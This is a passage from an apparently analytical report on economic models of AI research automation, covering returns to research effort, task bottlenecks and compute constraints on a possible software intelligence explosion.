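If half the tasks are automated, output can reach at most 2 times that of the human staff alone when σ is 0, 4 times when σ is 0.5, and about 5.9 times when σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, and Tadepalli takes his value from a model of automation in the wider economy.

The formula applies while α is below X/(L+X). Above that share, there is too little AI labour for the tasks AI can do, so people help with them and output is L + X. The table gives output as a multiple of what the human staff would achieve alone, with σ at 0.5.

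| Share of tasks AI can do | AI workforce 9 times the human staff | AI workforce 99 times the human staff | Unlimited AI workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.96 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| 99% | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, going from nine AI researchers per human researcher to an unlimited number raises output by only 11%. Increasing the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% does not raise output if there are nine AI researchers per human researcher.

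This is why the figure of 20 million researchers is a poor guide to the pace of research in 2026. If a company with 2,000 human researchers adds 20 million AI researchers that can do half the tasks, its output rises fourfold. The AI workforce would count in full only if AI could do 99.99% of the tasks. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise finds that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

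### Why the remaining human tasks come to govern growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out how such bottlenecks affect growth over time. They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that when one industry becomes much more productive than the rest, its products get so cheap that it shrinks as a share of the economy, as agriculture has. Spending shifts towards things that are essential and hard to improve, and growth increasingly depends on them.

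In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, until they do nearly all of them. Yet automated goods never make up more than about a third of economic output, and people earn the rest from the few tasks they still do.

The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose AI takes over half of all research tasks and then automation stops. With σ at 0.5, this eventually has the same effect as quadrupling the number of human researchers. Progress speeds up at first, but if ideas get harder to find, the growth rate gradually returns to its old level, which depended on how fast the number of human researchers was growing. Technology still ends up more advanced than it would have been without the automation.

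Continuing automation has a more lasting effect. If AI takes over 10% of the remaining tasks every year, a fixed human staff concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. With σ at 0.5, this is equivalent to growing the staff by about 23% a year, so research can progress at a steady exponential rate without any new people. However, Aghion and colleagues conclude that when tasks are complements, growth can explode only if AI takes over every task. If it takes over only a fixed fraction, human labour remains scarce and holds growth down.

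They also consider σ above one, where growth explodes even without further automation because machines can make up for any shortage of researchers. They see this result as a reason to treat complements (σ below one) as the natural case.

These calculations take the pace of automation as given. That is reasonable for most of economic history, but AI research produces the technology that automates it. If each advance in AI lets AI take over more of the research, the human share might shrink fast enough to cause an explosion without ever reaching zero.

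### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli adds this feedback to the task model. He separates two ways in which AI can get better at research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much output it produces per unit of inference compute on those tasks. With human staff and chips both fixed, the loop runs as follows:

1. Research output improves AI technology. Each improvement takes more effort than the last, by an amount that depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find (β) and how much parallel researchers duplicate each other's work (λ, which is 1 if there is no duplication and lower if there is some).
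2. A 1% improvement in technology shrinks the share of tasks left to humans by μ%.
3. The same 1% raises efficiency by η%, so the same chips support a larger AI workforce.
4. The larger share and the larger workforce raise research output according to the formula above, which improves technology again.

Progress slows if only one of efficiency and capability improves quickly, because research output then grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty of new ideas. If only efficiency improves quickly, the company moves right along a row of the table towards a ceiling that people set. If only capability improves quickly, it moves down a column and soon runs out of AI workers, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

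An explosion therefore requires both the efficiency returns, λη/β, and the capability returns, λμ/((1−σ)β), to be above one. Efficiency returns measure how many times the AI workforce doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns measure how many times the human ceiling doubles for the same increase in effort. The lower of the two eventually determines whether progress accelerates.

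In this model an explosion is possible even though people always have some tasks left. This is consistent with Aghion and colleagues, because even a tiny human share of tasks will eventually prevent an explosion if it stops shrinking, but not if it keeps shrinking fast enough. The model is useful to forecasters because they can look at how fast automation is proceeding now instead of guessing whether it will ever be complete.

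Tadepalli defines efficiency more broadly than usual. He treats quality and cost as interchangeable within a task, so a model that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient. As he acknowledges, the problem of the students and Alec Radford therefore recurs within each task. His definition would also count an AI with much better judgement than any human about which research to pursue as only an efficiency gain, which may understate what it could do.

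### Estimating the two returns

Nobody outside the companies has a list of which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses a model's time horizon, assuming that the model can do every task up to that length and none beyond it. If he knows how research hours are spread across short and long tasks, he can calculate how much the automated share of those hours grows as the horizon lengthens.

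He estimates the spread from the times that skilled people took on METR's test tasks. Above four hours, the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than a given length is roughly proportional to that length to the power −1.31. Each doubling of the time horizon therefore automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the work still left to people. If people still do 40% of the work, one doubling leaves them 16% and the next about 6%.

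The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, so with training compute fixed, a doubling would take about 285 days. He compares this with research effort, measured only by the number of staff at leading companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. After adjusting for σ, he gets capability returns of 3.45, which means each doubling of cumulative effort would raise the human ceiling about 11-fold, far more than the twofold increase the loop needs.

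Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. He estimates that it grows about 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than the staff. Dividing the continuous growth rates, 0.92 by 0.86, gives efficiency returns of 1.07. If these returns were 7% lower, the model would not produce an explosion.

The capability estimate is less safe than it looks because it depends on little data. Only 15 of the tasks with measured times take longer than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli includes tasks as short as one hour, the exponent drops from 1.31 to 0.52, which would lower the capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero has almost the same effect. With both changes, the returns fall to about 0.5.

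The tasks also have a clearer scope than real research, and a computer can score them. According to a report on Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* page, frontier models in October 2026 reliably handled well-defined tasks from Epoch AI's own work but failed at the more open-ended parts. If AI research contains many short but open-ended tasks, the time horizon overstates how much of it AI can do.

The efficiency estimate combines four sources. Three give annual growth rates between 0.92 and 1.17, while the fourth, which counts only gains that do not depend on the size of the training run, gives 0.09. Dropping the fourth source and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26. Using only the fourth would lower them to about 0.1.

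To allow for this uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from ranges he considered reasonable. Both returns were above one in 49% of the draws, only the capability return was in 37%, only the efficiency return was in 7%, and neither was in 7%.

The 49% is the fraction of Tadepalli's chosen inputs that satisfy the conditions of his model. He stresses that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. A true probability would have to include the chance that the model is wrong. Because the central estimate of efficiency returns is close to one, a modest change in how he weights his sources can change the fraction a lot. For instance, dropping the lowest source would raise the share of draws in which efficiency improves fast enough from 56% to about 70%. His inputs also come from a period when staff and compute were growing, and he leaves out experimental compute.

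His conclusion about which kind of progress is slower is more robust, because it doesn't depend on whether either return exceeds one. Efficiency returns were the lower ones in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates produced an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did.

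### Low-hanging fruit

In Tadepalli's model, a task that AI has learned to do stays useful because research keeps needing the same kinds of task. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) instead assumes that each possible improvement can be made only once. It compares improvements to apples on a tree, where a robot picks the low apples easily but can't reach the high ones.

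Suppose a week of human effort halves the number of apples left. AI agents can reach only 60% of the apples but, for the same money, clear those four times as fast. After one week's spending, agents alone would leave 44% of the apples and people alone would leave 50%. After two weeks' spending, people alone would leave 25%, while agents alone would leave about 40%, the share they can't reach.

Now suppose people work for three weeks before anyone turns on the agents. One apple in eight remains, and the agents can cut this to one in twenty, which would have taken people about 1.3 more weeks. Running the agents again achieves nothing, since no apples remain within their reach. People then go back to halving what is left each week, so the agents have saved about 1.3 weeks of human work once, without changing the pace afterwards.

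This undermines the headcount from the start of the section. If one agent is worth a week of human work on some algorithm, 20 million copies of the agent working on the same algorithm aren't worth 20 million weeks, because they all get equally far. The copies could still be useful if a company had millions of separate problems that nobody had looked at yet.

Cunningham and Shetty support their account with two examples from early 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on code for training a small language model. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a total improvement of 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but most were adjustments to settings and none was a new idea. In a public contest to train a model to the level of GPT-2 as fast as possible, a new training method invented by people cut the time by 21%, while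 two contributions from AI systems saved about 1% each.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent at that time was worth between a week and a month of professional effort on a given problem. Stronger models should find improvements that earlier ones could not. Each new generation would then bring another burst of progress, followed by another slowdown. In practice the bursts might merge, because companies release models often and each human discovery may open up more improvements for agents to find.

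In the self-improvement version of the model, the robot grows taller by eating the apples it picks. Whether the bursts add up to an explosion depends on how many apples hang just above its reach. If growing 10 centimetres lets the robot reach enough new apples to grow another 12, the next stage adds 14.4 centimetres, and growth accelerates for as long as the apples stay that dense. If the first 10 centimetres give it only enough to grow another 8, the next stage adds 6.4, and the robot stops after growing 50 centimetres in total.

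The model omits AI that helps people work faster, and it treats AI labour as abundant. Tadepalli objects that it therefore leaves out efficiency, which in his estimates is the more likely constraint. Research probably contains both recurring and one-off work. Running and debugging experiments is a recurring job, so automating it helps every later project, while tuning the settings of a particular algorithm is closer to a one-off job.

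### Growth spurts, and narrow gains

A growth spurt, or temporary acceleration, can end because AI improves only one part of a system. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model that needs two algorithms. Suppose each uses half the total compute and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by 82%, and making it infinitely efficient only doubles overall efficiency. The arithmetic is the same as for free coding, but here it limits the quality of the product instead of the speed of the researchers. Once the improvable algorithm uses almost no compute, the spurt ends unless AI starts improving the other one.

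Spurts can also end because an algorithm is nearly as good as it can be. For example, a kernel, the low-level code that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip, can become at most twice as fast if it already uses the chip at 50% efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve much more.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it is easy to check whether a change worked, for example in making finished models run faster. They expect it to help less with the basic design of new models, where a change that works in a small test may fail in a large training run. So a company could see large gains from AI on some projects while its best models improved at nearly the same pace as before.

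Even a sustained acceleration might be confined to the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms. Each gain in algorithmic efficiency may add less to broad capabilities than the one before. Suppose successive doublings of efficiency take 12, 9 and about 7 months, but raise broad capabilities by 40%, 20% and 10%. Algorithmic progress accelerates, while the annual growth of broad capabilities falls from 40% to about 27% and then 18%.

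A narrow acceleration could happen if better algorithms were enough for AI to surpass people at optimising code, but other skills needed data that was slow or costly to collect. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. It would also affect mathematics and much of programming, because computers can check answers there too, but they expect slower progress in messier fields.

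Progress in the narrow loop might also stall. If major advances in AI require something like vision or research taste, a system that excels only at optimisation will run out of improvements it can find until people open up new ones. But while trying to raise a benchmark score, the system might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after its release, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

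## Diminishing returns and the condition for acceleration

Even a laboratory where AI does all the research speeds up only if its AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists measured how quickly research gets harder in other fields well before anyone tried to measure this for AI.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) describes economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one. Growth has continued because the number of researchers has risen while their productivity has fallen. Computer chips are the clearest case. Transistor density has doubled about every two years for decades, but by 2020 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in farming, medicine and almost everywhere else they looked.

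The fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't by itself rule out an intelligence explosion. In roughly four decades, the number of chip researchers doubled just over four times, while transistor density doubled about 20 times. If chips could do chip research, and twice the density meant twice the researchers, the supply of researchers would have grown far faster than the number needed. Whether AI research accelerates therefore depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

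### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones proposed what became the standard formula for this in 1995. He wrote it for the productivity of a whole economy, but it works equally well with algorithmic efficiency, A:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the amount by which A rises per unit of time, and L is the amount of research labour. (A constant that sets the units is left out.) Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

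growth rate of A = L^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ describes how much a laboratory's current progress increases when it adds researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

The exponent β describes how much harder research gets as A rises. If β is 0, a fixed team keeps A growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the team's growth rate, so the next doubling takes twice as long. In the earlier example of the laboratory with a fixed staff, each doubling took 1.5 times as much work as the last, which corresponds to a λ of 1 and a β of about 0.58.

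If β were negative, past discoveries would make new ones easier, and even a fixed number of human researchers would keep speeding up. Studies of traditional industries and of software don't find this, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, so human research doesn't accelerate without more researchers.

### When the researchers are AI

Full automation changes the formula because L then depends on A. If a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers whenever A doubles, L is proportional to A. Putting this into the formula gives

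growth rate of A = constant × A^λ ÷ A^β = constant × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. The growth rate therefore rises if λ > β. Researchers usually write the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

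Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with a laboratory that has just automated its research and doubles its software in the first month. They assume λ = 1. The table follows their method and adds cases for r = 1 and r = 1.4.

| r | 1st doubling (days) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 | 41 | 55 | 74 | 100 | 300 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| 1.4 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 17 | 14 | 106 |
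| 3 | 30 | 19 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 74 |

When r is below 1, progress slows but doesn't stop, and it can still be very disruptive if it starts fast enough. With r at 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems in early 2025 from software, chips and spending combined. If r were 0.9 and the first doubling took only three days, the first year would bring about five years of progress at the 2025 rate, and the second year would bring about 1.5 years.

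When r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and A grows exponentially. r is unlikely to be exactly 1 by chance, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might hold progress near that point. They compare this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when many countries imposed restrictions as infections rose and lifted them as infections fell, which kept the spread close to steady for long periods.

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, as at the earlier laboratory with the growing AI workforce.

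### How fast progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues take their values for the exponents from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who estimated them for three fields of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The calculation behind the figure of 17 months mentioned earlier goes as follows:

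1. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes 1/1.31, or about 76%, as long as the last.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine.
4. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is one estimate of the current pace of software progress. Nine doublings then take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) months, or about 17 months.

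By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This calculation is cautious in starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months. That is the pace at companies that still rely on human researchers, but a company that had just automated all its research might already have a far larger workforce. If the first doubling took one month, as in Eth and Davidson's illustration, all nine would take less than four months.

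The value of λ, however, is hard to believe. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6, so researchers working in parallel would have to help each other far more than they duplicate each other's work. Economists usually assume the opposite. Tadepalli allows no λ above 1, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.4. Ho and Whitfill themselves call estimates above 1 unrealistic.

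Such values can appear because λ and β are hard to estimate separately from the data. If research labour and efficiency both grow exponentially, doubling both exponents fits the history just as well, because only their ratio affects the fit. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found the same problem in 67 years of data on the US economy. Research and productivity had risen so closely together that the data were worth only about three independent observations for separating the exponents. Ho and Whitfill hope that their estimates of r are sound even though their estimates of λ are not.

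That would be enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but not how fast, because the speed depends on the difference between λ and β. In the next table, only λ changes, while r stays at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months |
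| 0.4 | 0.29 | 93% | 55 months |

The evidence that progress would accelerate is consistent with a tenfold speed-up taking either a year and a half or four and a half years. With the lowest λ, A would have to double 30 times, a billionfold improvement, before progress was ten times as fast. Software might well reach its limits before then.

### Estimating r

Because r describes how hard the research is, regardless of who does it, researchers can estimate it from the history of human research. Eth and Davidson base their case for a software intelligence explosion on their finding that r is probably above 1.

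The simplest way to estimate r uses a period in which A and L both grew at steady rates. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, L^λ must have risen exactly as fast as A^β. This means that λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, and therefore

r = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L

For the US economy, r is far below 1. Between 1948 and 2014, the productivity of labour and capital grew by 1.41% a year while research input grew by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own method gives 0.32. Erdil and colleagues get about 0.25 from a statistical model that allows for random ups and downs. At 0.25, research effort has to grow 16-fold for productivity to double. If AI software were like the economy as a whole, automating the research would speed up progress briefly, and then progress would slow down.

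Estimates for software are higher because software has improved much faster than the economy. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a free and frequently updated chess program. They used its playing strength to calculate how much less computation each new version needed to play as well as the old ones. They counted a gain of about 99 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players, as a doubling of efficiency. For computer vision, they compared the fall in training compute with the growth in the number of people publishing on the subject. Ho and Whitfill later used a similar approach for language models, measuring research by the number of papers.

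| Field | Estimated by | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Erdil and colleagues | 0.25 | about 0.16–0.34 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.8 | |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.1 | |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.6 | |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | Erdil and colleagues | 3.5 | |
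| Vision and reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill | 1.2 or more | 0.73–2.09 for one, 0.38–2.71 for the other |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI software overall | Eth and Davidson | 1–4 | |

The range for the US economy is approximate and assumes that extra research helps at all. When Erdil and colleagues refitted their model to 100 resampled versions of the data, six of the fits implied that more research *slowed* productivity growth. They conclude that the data alone give only weak evidence that their measure of research affects productivity. Most people would reasonably believe that it does, but they need reasons beyond these data.

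Estimating r is hard partly because it is unclear which research to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because the relevant work ranged from electric generators to fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. For chess, one could count only the people who work on the best chess programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts close to zero, which leads to a lower estimate of r.

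The software fields in the table also differ in how much they resemble modern AI. Linear programming, logic solvers and the older chess programs don't use deep learning, the method behind language models, so Eth and Davidson give more weight to computer vision. Language models are the most relevant field, and the only one in which Ho and Whitfill's whole range lies above 1.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method for language models, which gives a different answer. It uses data from OpenAI between 2022 and 2025 instead of paper counts. They estimate that training efficiency grew at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year (a threefold rise each year), the company's compute at 1.3 and its staff at 0.85. Since compute made up about two thirds of research spending, they give it two thirds of the weight. Research input then grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15, so r is 1.1/1.15, or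 roughly 0.96. If staff were the only input, r would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. Whether r is above the threshold therefore depends on whether compute counts as research input.

Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 is a judgement. They start from the estimates for particular fields and raise them, perhaps by up to a factor of two for improvements after a model's main training run and by another factor of two for new capabilities. As a rough check, they look at algorithms in general, where the typical gain in efficiency on large problems was 28% a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. That gives an r of about 4. But nearly half the families of algorithms behind the 28% figure hardly improved, and for those r would be close to zero.

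Others have read the same evidence more cautiously. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls the work of Erdil and colleagues the most detailed study so far and concludes that returns may be high enough for growth to accelerate, but that the evidence isn't conclusive. *GATE* takes r to be about 1.25 but allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in β, so r could be well below 1 or far above it.

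### Which way the errors push

**Growing compute makes r look too high.** All the estimates for AI come from years when compute was also growing, so some of the progress attributed to researchers on the basis of paper counts must have come from larger and more numerous experiments. Chan and colleagues also note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute but fairly small ones at low compute. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. With a fixed stock of chips, r would therefore be lower than the historical estimates. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction would divide r by three, which puts all their central estimates below 1.

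This is the most serious known error because it is large enough to reverse the conclusion on its own. The others are smaller or could shift the result in either direction.

Counts of papers or authors are poor measures of research labour. Language model researchers have borrowed ideas from computer vision, for example, and a count of language papers misses that work. Leaving out neighbouring fields doesn't bias r if they grew at the same rate as the field in question. If they grew more slowly, the count exaggerates the growth of research and the estimate of r is too low, while faster growth makes it too high. Ho and Whitfill suspect that their estimate from OpenAI is too low because the company also draws on academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has. However, academic ideas may be of limited use to a company if nobody has tested them at large scale.

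The average researcher's productivity may also have changed. If a field attracts many newcomers who contribute less than the people already in it, a headcount overstates how fast useful research effort grew, so the true r is higher than the estimate.

Another problem is that the estimates measure the compute needed to *train* a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to *run* one. Eth and Davidson explain why the two can fall at different rates. Suppose researchers get the same performance from a model half the size. Each copy needs half as much compute to run, but training needs only a quarter as much, because the smaller model needs half as much data and half the compute for each piece of data. Measured by training, A has doubled twice, but the workforce has doubled only once. If all progress were like this, the measured r would have to be above 2, not 1,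 for progress to accelerate.

Other improvements, such as quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely), make a model more efficient to run but not to train. In image recognition, the compute needed to run a model halved about every 15 months, and the compute needed to train one about every 16. For language models, the price of running a model of a given ability halved about every 3.6 months after late 2021, while training compute halved about every eight. Prices also fell because chips got cheaper and profit margins narrowed, so the gap in efficiency gains is smaller. Estimating r from training efficiency probably doesn't make it much too high, and might make it too low.

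The estimates also leave out most of what companies do to a model after its main training run, such as teaching it to follow instructions or connecting it to tools. This makes r look too low. Anthropic once estimated informally that such work was equivalent to a threefold increase in training compute each year, slightly more than the 2.8-fold gain it cited for better training algorithms. Eth and Davidson infer that counting both would double r. That holds only if the existing researcher counts already include the people who did this work. Otherwise r would come out too high, because the calculation would add these people's results but not their labour.

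The effect of intelligence on the estimate of r is less clear. If more researchers can't substitute for more talented ones, the true r is higher than the estimate. But Ho and Whitfill point out that the output of AI research could be measured as intelligence instead of effective compute. Intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly, so this measure would lower r. Nobody has good data on how many additional researchers would match a given gain in intelligence.

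Finally, the Jones model may not hold for an AI workforce that grows a thousandfold in a few years. Economists have tested it where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. The formula keeps λ constant however large the workforce gets, which implies that enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill think this is implausible even for an unlimited number of researchers as good as Alec Radford, because the researchers would still have to wait for their experiments. If λ falls as the workforce grows, r falls too, and an acceleration could end long before software reaches its physical limits.

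Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistical analysis of historical data won't help much. They would rather give groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each group discovers. This would separate the contribution of people from that of compute, which can't be done with historical data because both grew together. The experiment would still be hard to run at the scale of the largest models, since few organisations have enough compute.

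### How long r could stay above 1

Even if r is above 1 when AI takes over the research, it has to fall eventually. At the physical limit of what a given stock of chips can do, more effort would bring no progress, and r would be zero. Progress starts to slow once r drops below 1, so the size of an explosion depends on how far AI software is from that limit when AI takes over.

Eth and Davidson think the limit to software improvement will be a long way off. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood. The largest training runs of early 2025 used close to 10²⁶, and they expect the first AI able to automate all AI research to need much more. If a brain can learn with so little computation, better software should be able to reduce the computation needed to train a comparable AI by a factor of at least 100. They also see no reason to think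 humans are close to the highest possible intelligence.

However, a factor of 100 is fewer than seven doublings of A, and Chan and colleagues calculate that it takes eight or nine for progress to become ten times as fast. A training run of 10²⁸ operations would leave room for about 13 doublings. The comparison also leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth, which an AI might have to learn during training. Estimates of the brain's computation are also very uncertain.

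If r falls as software improves, the date of full automation also matters. Human researchers will use up some of the easier improvements before then, so the sooner AI takes over the research, the more likely r is to still be above 1.

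## Whether compute and data hold the loop back

In the condition r > 1, researchers are the only input to research. But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, usually by training models. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 100 experiments a week and its staff propose 100. If it adds AI researchers until they propose 10,000 a week, the chips can still run only 100. The laboratory does gain something, because it can pick the 100 most promising ideas and design each experiment more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research group Forethought calls a shortage of compute the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but is mostly unconvinced by it.

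AI companies already use most of their R&D compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite ratios similar to OpenAI's 90% for Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models. Spending on this scale shows that companies find experiments valuable at current prices, but not how well they could manage with the same number of experiments and far more thought. With a fixed stock of chips, running AI systems as researchers would also leave less computing time for their experiments.

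### How far thought can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution, σ, can describe how easily research labour replaces experimental compute, just as it described how easily automated tasks replace human ones. Forethought uses a standard formula for the pace of progress:

pace = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experimental compute and L is research labour, and both equal 1 today. Because they have equal weights, a 1% increase in either currently raises the pace by the same amount. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table keeps compute fixed and adds labour, with today's pace set to 1.

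| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

A hundred times as much labour makes progress almost twice as fast if σ is 0.5, and 30 times as fast if σ is 2. At 0.5, adding even more labour barely helps. Epoch AI argued for a bottleneck using an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which would cap AI progress at about six times today's pace. According to Forethought, economists' estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which correspond to caps of about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

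A laboratory that has reached such a cap will then slow down, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what lasting acceleration on fixed chips would require:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is r > 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort has to exceed 1. This is the correction that divided Ho and Whitfill's estimates by three.
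- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, the case in which even a fixed human staff would keep speeding up. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible.

These conditions concern the long run. If σ is 0.83, progress could still become many times faster before the shortage of chips ended the acceleration.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ for AI research. Each of their 27 observations covers one year at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database. They took wages from financial statements where possible, and otherwise mostly from job postings and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used the rental rate of the chips each company was probably using. They used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and assumed that research compute was always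 a third as large, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from changes in relative prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies can easily substitute one for the other, they should have responded by using far more compute per researcher. When the relative price of compute halves, a company that minimises its costs will use 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. This ratio stays the same if σ is 0, doubles if σ is 1, and rises sixfold if σ is 2.58. Whitfill and Wu plot the logarithm of the ratio against the logarithm of the relative price, allowing for permanent differences between companies. The slope of the line, 2.58, is their estimate of σ, which would make labour and compute easy substitutes.

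Whitfill and Wu then counted compute in near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to a company's largest training run. Researchers may need experiments this large because results from much smaller models may not carry over. Each one costs the price of compute multiplied by the size of the largest run. If compute becomes half as expensive while the largest run becomes ten times as big, each experiment costs five times as much. Raw compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, but near-frontier experiments were getting more expensive. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their research money on compute, as one would expect if researchers can't do without these experiments. When Whitfill and Wu added training compute to the calculation, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero,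 the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

| Data | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check. But compute becomes a bottleneck below 1, and 0.89 is slightly below that, so even the more optimistic result depends on how they price the chips.

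The choice of unit matters this much because better algorithms let a laboratory run more of its old experiments, but not necessarily more useful ones. Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient. With the same compute, a laboratory can run twice as many of its old experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs have doubled, so research effort doubles whatever σ is, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. However, the new algorithms also make the next frontier model better. If an experiment is informative only when it uses at least 1% as much compute as the full training run, the laboratory can run no more useful experiments than before. It has twice the researchers for the same number of useful experiments, and with σ near zero the loop stalls. Chan and colleagues therefore conclude that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion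 to frontier training runs, but they add that nobody knows whether they do.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between their two estimates. The data on raw compute are better, but adding training compute to the calculation completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right unit.

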